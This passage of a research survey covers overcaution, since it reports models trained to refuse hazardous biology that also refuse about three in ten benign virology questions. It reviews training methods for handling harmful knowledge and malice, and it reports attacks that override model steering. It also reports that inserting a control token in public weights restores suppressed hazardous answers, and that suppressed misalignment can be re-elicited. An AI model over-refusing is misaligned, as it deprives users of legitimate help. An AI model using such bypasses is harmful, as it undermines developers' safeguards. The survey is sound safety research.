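Probes gave the result most relevant to recognition. Sam and colleagues fed harmful and harmless web texts to each model and recorded its final-layer activations at the last token. They trained a linear classifier on 500 examples of each kind and tested it on new ones. The classifier separated the two kinds best in the model that had seen tags from the start. Without tags, an early start helped only slightly. The first and middle layers showed similar trends but separated the texts less well.

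Tagging, unlike deletion, seems to improve a model's internal representation of harm. This result supports labelling harmful text, and it is more relevant than Korbak and colleagues' GLUE scores because the task involves harm. The test is also closer to default mode, since training a probe doesn't change the network.

The labels weaken the result somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini decided which texts counted as harmful for the probe, and the classifiers that tagged the training data also imitated its judgements. A model trained to predict those judgements should reproduce them well even if it has not become better at noticing other signs of hostility. Web pages also differ from conversations. A test on fraudulent and honest emails with the same vocabulary would be better evidence of whether a model can recognise an adversary.

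A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information in its answers. SafeBeam does use it, and works best with the same early start that produces the best separation, which suggests that the tag's probability draws on this representation. Nobody has checked whether the model would answer correctly if asked directly whether a message was hostile.

### How the context chooses the author

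Under ordinary decoding, recognising hostile text can make a model more likely to write it. Castillo and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. The model weights each source's predictions by how probable that source is given the text so far, as in the earlier sum over types of author.

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability that a text comes from Wikipedia and 10% that it comes from Reddit, and that the chance of an insult coming next is 0.1% on Wikipedia and 5% on Reddit. The overall chance of an insult is then about 0.6%. Now add two sentences to the text, each ten times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The odds of Wikipedia fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 11, and the chance of an insult rises to 4.6%, even if neither sentence contains one. If the source were instead a fixed input set to Wikipedia, the chance would stay at 0.1%.

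An assistant in a dispute faces the same problem, because its opponent writes half of the conversation. Each hostile message is evidence that more hostile text will follow, which makes a hostile reply from the assistant more likely. Post-training counteracts this, but it has to overcome a tendency the model learned over the whole of pretraining.

The experiment with artificial grammars showed that supplying the source as an input can weaken recognition. Higuchi and colleagues also found that the average prediction error hardly changed, because the models became better at using the settings when given them. A developer who watched only the training error would therefore miss the loss of recognition.

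Developers already use such labels for other purposes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), on which the Wikipedia example draws, found that labels for a document's topic improved training about as much as labels for its source. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a large open model with the type, language, domain and source placed before each text. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the model still read these labels but was no longer trained to predict them. That may make sense for efficiency, but doing the same with harm labels would remove the part of training that teaches the model to expect harm.

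### A control channel that the text cannot rewrite

Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle, a model with two parts. An encoder processes a list of features that the coming passage should or should not have, and a decoder writes the passage. The decoder reads from the encoder but sends nothing back, so the words of a conversation cannot change what the encoder holds.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into components that people can often interpret. The researchers began with 65,536 components from another language model, removed the poor ones and grouped the rest, which left 844 features for the 3-billion-parameter version. Each passage was about 256 tokens long.

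During training, the encoder received features taken from the passage that the decoder had to predict. This leaked part of the answer, so the decoder learned to rely on the encoder. To strengthen this reliance, the researchers cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between passages and attached continuations from elsewhere, which made the features a better guide to what followed than the preceding text.

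When the model writes something new, there is no finished passage to take features from, so Mancelle predicts the next passage's features from the text so far and passes them to the encoder. The context therefore still decides the mode indirectly, unless a developer sets the features. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might manipulate these predictions, though they expect this would require access to the model's internals.

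### Steering and resistance to attack

To test the channel, the researchers steered each model towards a concept and asked it unrelated questions. When they steered Mancelle towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, it compared the beef to a blue-chip stock. A language model rated how strongly the concept was present, from 0 to 2. Attackers then added text to the question to remove the concept from the answer.

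In the first attack below, a language model proposed up to eight suffixes per concept. In the second, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning wrote the suffixes, and a concept counted as removed if its score fell by at least 0.5 while the answer stayed fluent. The third attack optimised artificial tokens directly, which needs access to the model.

| Steering method | Score before attack | After proposed suffixes | Concepts removed by trained attacker | Score after artificial tokens |
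|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.33 | 1.23 | 2 of 37 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 37 of 39 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 36 of 38 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow such instructions | 1.66 | 1.41 | 21 of 47 | 0.56 |

The channel was much harder to override than an instruction in the prompt. The fine-tuned Pythia is the fairest comparison, because it was trained on the same steered conversations as Mancelle but without the special pretraining. It expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle, even after the first attack, but the more powerful attacks overrode its steering. So post-training can produce strong steering, and the separate channel mainly adds resistance to attacks. But an attacker who could also write into Mancelle's inner layers cut its score to 0.38.

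Mancelle-400M, the version with 400 million parameters, was tested more strictly, against an ordinary model of about the same size trained on the same data. It reached a concept score of 1.51, while the ordinary model scored 0.76 with an instruction in its prompt and 0.93 with separate fine-tuning for each concept. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

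This control came with lower general ability. Mancelle-400M scored 0.15 on a combined measure, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary model. Castillo and colleagues attribute a smaller deficit in the 3B model to repeated training data, but both of the smaller models repeated their data, so repetition cannot fully explain the gap between them.

A developer worried about malice would want to steer a model away from a concept. Reversing the features for a concept suppressed it with less loss of fluency than other methods. Describing the concept's absence in words strengthened it, so a developer who typed "never threatening" into this interface might get a more threatening model.

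### Predicting and simulating hostile people

None of the three studies tested a model on predicting what a hostile person would do next. If a model had to write that person's words, SafeBeam would probably make the same error as sampling under the good token, because it discards candidates that lead to a threat. A developer can avoid this by reading the tag's probability without discarding any candidates, but that probability only indicates that harm is likely and doesn't distinguish a bluff from a threat the extortionist will carry out.

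Mancelle's forecasts could be more specific because they cover 844 features. If some of those track threats or deceit, a developer could check the forecast for them, then set different features for the model's reply. The model could then predict hostility without imitating it, which is hard for an ordinary model because both depend on the same estimate of who is writing. Castillo and colleagues did not test this use. Their robustness tests fixed the reply's features at full strength during the attacks, so the results measure how well the decoder follows the channel, not how well the model predicts an opponent's behavior.

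The studies also did not test whether the models could simulate hostile characters. Putting a harm tag in the prompt should make a model trained with tags more likely to write harmful text, since the tag appeared only in such text during training. A company could use this for rehearsals, with the same risk of misuse as the bad token. With Mancelle, the company could set features for hostility, but the published examples of steering concern subjects such as rental services and ecology. Getting a model to pursue a victim patiently over a long conversation is much harder than getting it to write about mortgages in every answer.

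In default mode, the evidence for the harm tag is stronger. Its forecast is available at every token without a special prompt, and the probe results suggest that it reflects a real difference in how the model represents harmful text. Mancelle also makes forecasts by default, but these then affect its replies, so a hostile conversation can still make the replies more hostile. To prevent that, a developer has to set the features before the conversation turns hostile, or run a monitor that detects when they need to be set.

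## Training a model to predict the answers it must refuse

Maini and colleagues trained a model to predict a tag that marks harmful text. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) instead trained a model to answer dangerous questions when a special token is present and to refuse them when it is absent. Their method, Token Inoculation, deals with hazardous biology rather than malice, but they also tested whether a model refuses more accurately when it has learned the answers it withholds.

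The idea comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on examples of unwanted behaviour and add an instruction to produce that behaviour. The model comes to associate the behaviour with the instruction, and shows it much less when developers later run the model without the instruction.

### Marking sentences, then pairing answers with refusals

Lee and colleagues started from finished assistants, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. In the first stage, they continued pretraining on a mix of 10,000 general documents and 5,000 biology documents from WMDP, a public collection of texts and exam questions on hazardous subjects. They put the inoculation token before each biology sentence that scored as hazardous.

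To define the score, they collected sentences with laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", and sentences with clinical terms such as "patient" and "mortality". A small language model turned each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With m as the average vector of the laboratory sentences, c as that of the clinical ones and s as the vector of a new sentence,

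hazard score = cos(s, m − c).

The score is high for sentences that resemble laboratory work more than clinical work, which is a crude measure of danger. A threshold of 0.15 marked 40.5% of the biology sentences. In one of the paper's examples, the token precedes an ordinary immunology sentence about the immune cells that control Epstein-Barr virus infection.

The second stage fine-tuned the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the same documents, with the token directly before the answer letter. For 500 of these questions, the data also included a copy with no token and a refusal instead of the answer. About 7,000 harmless examples helped preserve the model's other abilities.

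In both stages, the researchers excluded the token from the training objective. The model learns to react to the token but not to predict it, so it doesn't produce a running prediction of harm like the one SafeBeam uses.

Both stages contributed. When the first stage contained no marks, the final model still answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 17.9% for the full method. The network's internal scores offer a possible explanation, since adding the token made words such as "Cannot" less likely whether or not the first stage contained marks, but made "virus" more likely only when it did. Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates a switch for refusals, and that the earlier marking determines which subject the switch covers.

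### Accuracy on hazardous and general questions

| Qwen2.5-14B | Hazardous biology | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |

General accuracy is an average over exam questions in biology, virology and non-scientific subjects. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model can score below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

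Plain refusal training used the same kinds of refusals and harmless examples but no answers under the token. It suppressed hazardous answers the most, but it also greatly reduced performance on everything else. The researchers score each run by the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept. For Token Inoculation these shares are about 0.77 and 0.90, which gives a score of 0.83. Plain refusal training was also erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in this score over three runs, compared with 0.03 for Token Inoculation.

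Such an unstable baseline may make the method look better than good refusal training would. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 frontier models on biological questions, found that models can refuse more in high-risk areas without refusing more harmless biology questions, so developers can evidently get selective refusals in other ways. The method's results also vary between models. In Phi-4-14B, plain refusal training scored 0.76 on the combined measure and Token Inoculation scored 0.79. In Llama 3.1-8B, Token Inoculation left accuracy on hazardous questions at 30.2% and lowered general accuracy from 71.9% to 56.2%.

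The hazardous knowledge remains in the network. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained with the chat format refused 86.3% of hazardous questions without the token. When the provider inserted the token at the start of the reply, the model refused none and answered 80.4% correctly, about as many as before training. The training therefore preserved answers the model mostly knew already.

### Written answers

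Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison without answer options, using one training run per method. A language model judged whether each reply was correct. A reply counted as actionable if at least one of three other judgements was that it contained procedures, quantities or similar details that could help someone produce a biological hazard.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: actionable | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
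|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Plain refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

The RMU model almost never refuses and mostly gives wrong answers, some of which still contain usable details. On the 142 most dangerous questions, 38.7% of its replies were actionable, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation and 2.8% for plain refusal training.

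The model trained with Token Inoculation refused 50 of the 166 virology questions (30.1%), even though they are benign. Correct answers fell only from 57 to 49, so most of these refusals probably replaced wrong answers. Accuracy therefore dropped little, but the model would still refuse about three in ten of a virologist's innocent questions.

### Does knowing the answer make refusals more selective?

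Models trained with Token Inoculation refuse more selectively than models given plain refusal training, perhaps because they learn the answers as well as the refusals. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the answers under the token were correct.

Every run started from the same model, saved after the first stage. The researchers fine-tuned it with five different shares of correct answers, from 30% to 100%, and did five runs at each level. They held the refusals, the harmless examples and the training settings constant. They kept only runs that refused more than 10% of hazardous questions and less than half of the virology questions, and 24 of the 25 did.

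They measured two things in each run. Retained knowledge was the model's accuracy on hazardous questions with the token supplied. Selectivity described its behaviour without the token:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions).

A model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of benign ones has a selectivity of 0.75. If it instead refuses 60% of the benign ones, its selectivity is 0.25.

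Training on more correct answers raised retained knowledge, and the runs that retained more refused more selectively. The rank correlation between retention and selectivity was 0.54, where 1 would mean that both measures put the runs in the same order. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Still, it accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the rankings, so other factors caused much of the difference between runs.

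A second version used written answers with a median length of 84 words. Across 15 runs, the correlation was 0.68. With single-sentence answers, the trend was in the same direction but weaker.

Randomisation does not fully rule out confounding in these correlations, because the experimenters assigned each run's share of correct answers but correlated selectivity with the accuracy the run reached. Some accident of training could have raised both accuracy and selectivity. Correlating selectivity with the assigned share avoids this problem. In the version with long answers, that correlation was 0.52, with a p-value of 0.045, which is weaker evidence in the same direction.

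The experiment may also show the effect of practice in using knowledge rather than the effect of having it, because every run began with the same knowledge and kept it. With four options, training answers that are correct 30% of the time are barely better than random letters, so working out the right answer does little to help the network predict them. It helps a lot when all the training answers are correct. Wrong answers might also damage the model more generally, which could make its refusals less precise. Runs with wrong answers to questions on an unrelated subject would help rule this out.

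Lee and colleagues favour the explanation that the model uses its hazardous knowledge to decide what to refuse. To give the right answer under the token, the network has to represent that answer internally, and it can then learn to base refusals on the same representation. Activations recorded just before the reply fit this account. The researchers ordered the questions along the activations' main direction of variation, which ran roughly from benign to hazardous, with considerable overlap between the two kinds. At any given point along this direction, the plain refusal model refused both kinds at the same rate. The model trained with Token Inoculation refused up to 100% of the hazardous questions but at most about a third of the benign virology questions at the same point, so it was responding to more than a general resemblance to dangerous biology.

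### Knowledge that a model uses but does not express

Of the work on labelled text, this experiment comes closest to showing that a model's default behaviour can draw on knowledge it does not express. Other researchers found such knowledge with probes, extra training or altered decoding, which leaves open whether the model uses it in ordinary operation. Here the researchers changed only the training answers that followed the token, then tested the model without the token. Its refusals changed even though the refusal examples stayed the same.

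*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a related model, which was trained to write replies that fitted a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. That model acted on knowledge it would not state because its training examples demonstrated this behaviour. In Token Inoculation, no training example showed the model how to use a hidden answer when deciding whether to refuse.

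A model can sometimes refuse well without knowing the answers. Rathi and Radford trained a model without medical tokens, and it refused medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. But those ordinary requests had nothing to do with medicine. Virology and hazardous biology are harder to separate because they share vocabulary. Even in the easier medical test, a model trained with whole documents filtered out did poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

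### From pathogens to hostile people

Hostile and honest messages often use the same words, so recognising malice is more like separating virology from hazardous biology than like separating medicine from everything else. A model that had learned what a payment reminder and an extortion attempt each lead to might stop treating every stern demand as a threat, just as the biology model came to refuse fewer virology questions.

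In the biology experiments, however, the unwanted behaviour is stating a fact about pathogens, so hiding the answer also hides the behaviour. Malice is a tendency to hurt people, which requires few facts. Training a model to write an extortionist's letters under a token would teach it about extortion, but would also give it practice as an extortionist. We can't tell from the biology results whether that practice would affect how the model behaves without the token.

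Refusing a question is also different from predicting an opponent. To refuse, a model only has to classify a request as unacceptable. An agent that faces a demand for 60 of 100 units needs to estimate how likely the opponent is to destroy everything, and a refusal doesn't provide that estimate. Selective refusal is therefore evidence of recognition in default mode, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict what an opponent will do.

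Suppressing an unwanted response does not by itself produce the useful one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examined models that affirm users' false claims and found that inoculation prompting rarely led them to give the correct answer instead.

A direct test would use conversations with hostile people. Researchers would train the model to predict the hostile person's next move when the token is present, and would vary how often the training data showed the move that person actually made. They would then ask the model, without the token, which new conversations were hostile and what would happen next.

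### Tokens and prompts that govern conduct

Nobody has run that test, but there is related work on inoculation prompting, which covers conduct rather than facts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples that normally cause emergent misalignment, including examples of insecure code and odd tastes in art. When tested without the sentence, the models still showed the narrow behaviour in the examples, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the same examples without it.

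Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. The training error for an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. If a model gives a malicious answer a probability of 2%, the error is 3.9. If the instruction raises the probability to 80%, the error is only 0.2, and there is much less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. A meaningless trigger phrase did not work, so a new token must acquire a meaning before it can work.

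This explanation poses a problem for adversary modelling. If inoculation protects a model's disposition by leaving it less to learn from the examples, the model may also learn less about hostile behaviour.

Part of the effect may not depend on the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed, arbitrary prompt can also make the traits a model learns depend on that prompt, including traits the developer wanted to keep. Varying the wording restored the wanted traits but also increased the unwanted ones. Token Inoculation includes a partial check on this. It scored 0.83 on the combined measure with marks in the first stage and 0.70 without them.

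The results for abusive behaviour conflict. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, trained a model on persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit debating forum. Four of the five instructions they tried during training reduced harassment in its later replies more than a safety instruction added only when the model was used. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a new token trained to represent the unwanted trait. This worked well for reckless advice but failed for harassment. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen's harassment score fell only from 24.7 to 20.2, and the score of another model, OLMo, rose from 8.8 to 19.7.

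*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) came closest to applying the marking idea to malice. Before post-training, the researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a quarantine mode, named by a new token. Some documents described systems that helped malicious users, often with sadistic harms. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token.

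| Condition | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The same model, told it is in "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The documents more than halved both rates, but including the ordinary English word "quarantine" in the prompt brought most of the misalignment back, even without the token. An English inoculation prompt reduced risky advice more than the documents did and reduced broader misalignment about as much. The method also did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. O'Brien and colleagues measured the model's behavior but did not test whether the documents had improved its understanding of sadistic users.

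Other studies also find that suppressed behaviour can be brought back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour put the network in an internal state close to its state during training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that the triggers can be hard to predict. The trained token used by Africa and Holmes was harder to imitate. Typing the instruction made 32% of one model's answers misaligned after inoculation in English, compared with 0.1% after inoculation with the token. Restoring the token brought the trait back, so the training had hidden it without removing it.

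### Control of the token and the weights

Lee and colleagues assume that only the provider controls the token and the model's weights, while users can only send text and read the output. Under this assumption, a user who types the token gains nothing, because the model learned to answer only when its own reply starts with the token. Typing the token into a question raised the refusal rate for hazardous questions from 86.3% to 88.8%.

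It also increased refusals of harmless questions. If the provider's software breaks the typed token into ordinary pieces, Qwen refuses 77.7% of the virology questions instead of 25.3%. Typing the intact token made Llama refuse nearly everything, including 99.2% of questions on non-scientific subjects. An opponent who learned the string might use it to disable an AI negotiator.

The assumption fails for models with public weights, since anyone who has the weights can insert the token. In the hazardous biology case, inserting it gives that person answers to exam questions. If a developer had used the token to confine malicious conduct, inserting it would give that person a model that behaves maliciously.

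A provider that keeps control could switch the token on for hidden predictions or staff exercises, much like Korbak and colleagues' tags. The model that talks to the opponent would run without the token, so it would have only whatever recognition carried over from training with it.

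## Confining knowledge to removable parts of the network

Token Inoculation leaves hazardous knowledge in the network, and anyone with the weights can access it by inserting the token. Gradient routing suits a developer who wants to remove the knowledge from the released model. It confines what the network learns from chosen data to a chosen region. After training, the developer ablates that region (deletes it or sets it to zero).

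*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for developers who can find and label only some of the text they want to remove. Filtering leaves the unlabelled text in the training data, and the model learns from it.

### Masking the backward pass

Training on a piece of text consists of a forward pass, in which the network predicts the tokens, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, so every prediction still uses the whole network. In the backward pass, it blocks the gradients from reaching some parts of the network, depending on how the developer labelled the text.

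Cloud and colleagues do this with a mask, m, on the output h of a unit in the network:

output = m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h).

Here stop(h) has the same value as h, but no gradient flows through it. The output is therefore h for any value of m, but the unit receives m times its usual gradient. The unit learns normally from a text when m is 1 and learns nothing from it when m is 0. For the forget set, the data whose effect should be removable, the developer sets m to 0 outside the removable region. For the retain set, the developer sets m to 1 everywhere.

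Suppose a network has only two units, whose outputs are the parameters a and b, and its answer is a + b. Both parameters start at 0, and the developer wants to be able to remove b. For a text in the forget set, the right answer is 1 and the error is ½(a + b − 1)². The gradient for each parameter is a + b − 1, which is −1 at the start. With a step size of 0.5, one step of ordinary training raises both parameters to 0.5, which makes the answer correct. If the developer deletes b, the network still answers 0.5, so half of what it learned remains.

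With gradient routing, the mask for a is 0, so a stays at 0. The first update raises b to 0.5, the second raises it to 0.75, and further updates bring it close to 1. Deleting b then returns the answer to 0, as if the network had never been trained on the text.

### Absorption

Suppose the network is then trained on an unlabelled text that teaches the same thing, so both parameters can change. If b is already 1, the answer is already right, so the gradient is 0 and a does not change. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Labelled examples create features in the removable region, and those features also help predict related unlabelled text, which leaves little error for the rest of the network to learn from.

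Absorption requires the region to be active when the network processes the unlabelled text. DEMix, an older method, gives each kind of data its own module and runs only that module. In the example, b would be off for the unlabelled text, so the answer would be 0 and a would learn everything the developer had tried to keep out of it.

Absorption can extend to related tokens. In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of its internal state. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

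The researchers tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of five layers and routed words to them according to how typical each word was of these stories. After training, they deleted the added neurons and repaired some of the damage by briefly training the model on 64 other stories.

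When some of the forget stories had no label, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, both immediately and after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forget stories. DEMix failed unless every story had a label. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

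For the most typical words, the mask on the original neurons was as low as −0.75. A negative mask reverses the learning, so the original neurons were trained to predict a word like "tree" badly. This could explain part of the result without any absorption. Preliminary measurements by Cloud and colleagues suggest that this reversal isn't the main cause, since the ablated model was also worse than a filtered one at predicting unrouted words in the forget stories.

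The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those neurons initially raised the error more on general text (by 1.939) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.687). The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text to repair it, and retrained it on two of the hazardous texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. The error ended 0.182 above its original level on the hazardous texts and 0.032 above it on general text. These increases mean that the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability on the hazardous texts and 3% less on general text.

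Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the result (0.171), so the network had lost more than those words. But the comparison is uneven, because the general repair used about four million tokens and the hazardous retraining used only two documents. A control that ablated 80 ordinary neurons per layer would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the routing.

### Selective Gradient Masking

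Blocking the gradient at a unit's output also cuts off the earlier layers that feed into the unit, which distorts their training, and still lets text from the forget set update the weights after the unit. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with Selective Gradient Masking. For text in the forget set, this method computes all the gradients normally, then sets those outside the removable region to zero just before the update. It switches the region off during training on text known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text without a reliable label trains the whole network in the usual way.

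Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, the removable region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. They withheld the labels from a growing share of the Spanish text and measured how much Spanish remained after they ablated this region. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after ablation its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage was about 0.7%. For filtering it is 100% by definition, because the model learns from all the text that the filter misses.

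Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring which parameters unlabelled text would change. Spanish text mainly changed the removable region, and English text mainly changed the rest. However, Spanish is easy to separate because it has its own words. A fraudster's emails contain the same words as honest ones, so leakage would probably be higher for knowledge of fraud.

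In the second, more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own article classifier. They compared their method with a weak filter, which deleted the biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To compare the losses, they expressed each as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could skip and still predict the text equally well.

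| Method | Loss on general topics | Loss on related topics | Loss on biology | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 5% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |

The filtered models improved on general topics because they spent the same compute on a narrower range of text. Selective Gradient Masking had a 5% penalty on those topics (the paper's introduction gives 6%), but it removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects.

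The last column shows how many tokens of biology fine-tuning each model needed before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text, needed only 13 million. Most of the knowledge RMU hides is evidently still in the network, while a model trained with Selective Gradient Masking has to relearn biology almost from scratch.

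Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the forget set, the topic closest to hostile conduct in these experiments. Again, for any given level of general performance, their method removed more of the targeted knowledge than either filter did.

### A full version and a public version

A network with a removable region can serve as two models, the full version and one without the region and the knowledge in it. A developer could release the second version to the public and reserve the full one for people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers.

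The full version is useful only if it has learned the subject well, and the settings that work best for removal can prevent that. Before ablation, the model in the table was already 85% worse at biology by the compute measure, apparently because the small region could not learn as much as a whole network. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the region and let biology text update some of the shared parameters, the full version was 30% worse. The public version then retained a little more biology and was 88% worse instead of 99%.

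Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every layer of a network. Training on a subject's text always updates that subject's module and, with a fixed probability, the shared parameters. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four modules can be turned on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Turning on several modules together did not make any of them perform worse.

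When only half of the training data had labels, the ablated model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model at 85%, so the modules again absorbed unlabelled text. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method performed about as well as separate filtered models, though Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once. They do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation.

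These methods have to start from an untrained network. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead moved hazardous knowledge within large models that others had already trained. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Intern-S2, which are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and the Gemma model has 26 billion, with about 4 billion active.

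The researchers found the eight experts in each layer that the router used most disproportionately for hazardous text, copied them, and weakened the originals. They then trained the model so that hazardous text changed only the copies and general text changed only the original experts, while the router learned to send each kind of text to the matching group. Next, they removed the copies and used RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the network. They then put the copies back, post-trained the full model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and removed the copies again to make the public version.

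The table gives the finished models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. The ordinary model had the same post-training but no relocation.

| Model and removed subject | Hazardous: ordinary | Hazardous: full | Hazardous: public | General: ordinary | General: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 84.0% | 81.7% | 42.8% | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 84.5% | 78.6% | 55.0% | 84.8% | 82.5% |
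| Gemma 4, biology | 78.8% | 76.4% | 41.3% | 74.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 55.3% | 50.3% | 27.3% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 59.1% | 55.8% | 29.8% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 51.1% | 45.1% | 34.0% | 74.9% | 73.3% |

The full versions came within 2.3 to 6.0 points of the ordinary models, so most of the knowledge had moved rather than disappeared. Before post-training, putting the copied experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy on hazardous biology from 32.4% to 80.8%.

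Removing the experts alone lowered Qwen3.5's score only from 83.2% to 62.9%, and RMU accounted for the rest of the drop. RMU without the relocation lowered the score to 41.6%, but post-training raised it back to 78.8%, even though the instructions contained no life science. When the full model went through the same post-training, the router sent related material to the copied experts, so removing them also removed much of what the model had relearned.

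Someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts, so they cannot repeat this procedure. In the closest test of that situation, Jin and colleagues post-trained the cleaned model without its hazardous experts, and its biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. The separation is therefore much more secure while the developer controls the training than after the weights are public.

### Removing malice removes knowledge of it

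In all these studies, a higher error on the forget set counts as success. If the forget set consisted of text about malice, that error would measure how badly the model predicts malicious people. If ablation raised the error on threats by 0.182 per token, as it did for hazardous biology in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a 20-token threat would become about 38 times less probable to the model. Better removal methods would make these predictions even worse, because their aim is a model that matches one trained on perfectly filtered data.

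The children's stories suggest what such a model might do. Cloud and colleagues asked a model trained without text about trees to continue a story that begins with a big oak tree. It wrote, "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob," and then had Bob go to a shop to buy thread. The model wrote fluently and fitted the unknown thing into a familiar pattern. The ablated model did worse, with broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy."

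By analogy, a negotiating system with no knowledge of spite might mistake a spiteful opponent for a greedy one. In the earlier bargaining problem, it would put the chance of spite near zero and refuse an offer that it might have done better to accept. It couldn't detect the mistake from its own reasoning, since greed plausibly explains a demand for 60 units out of 100.

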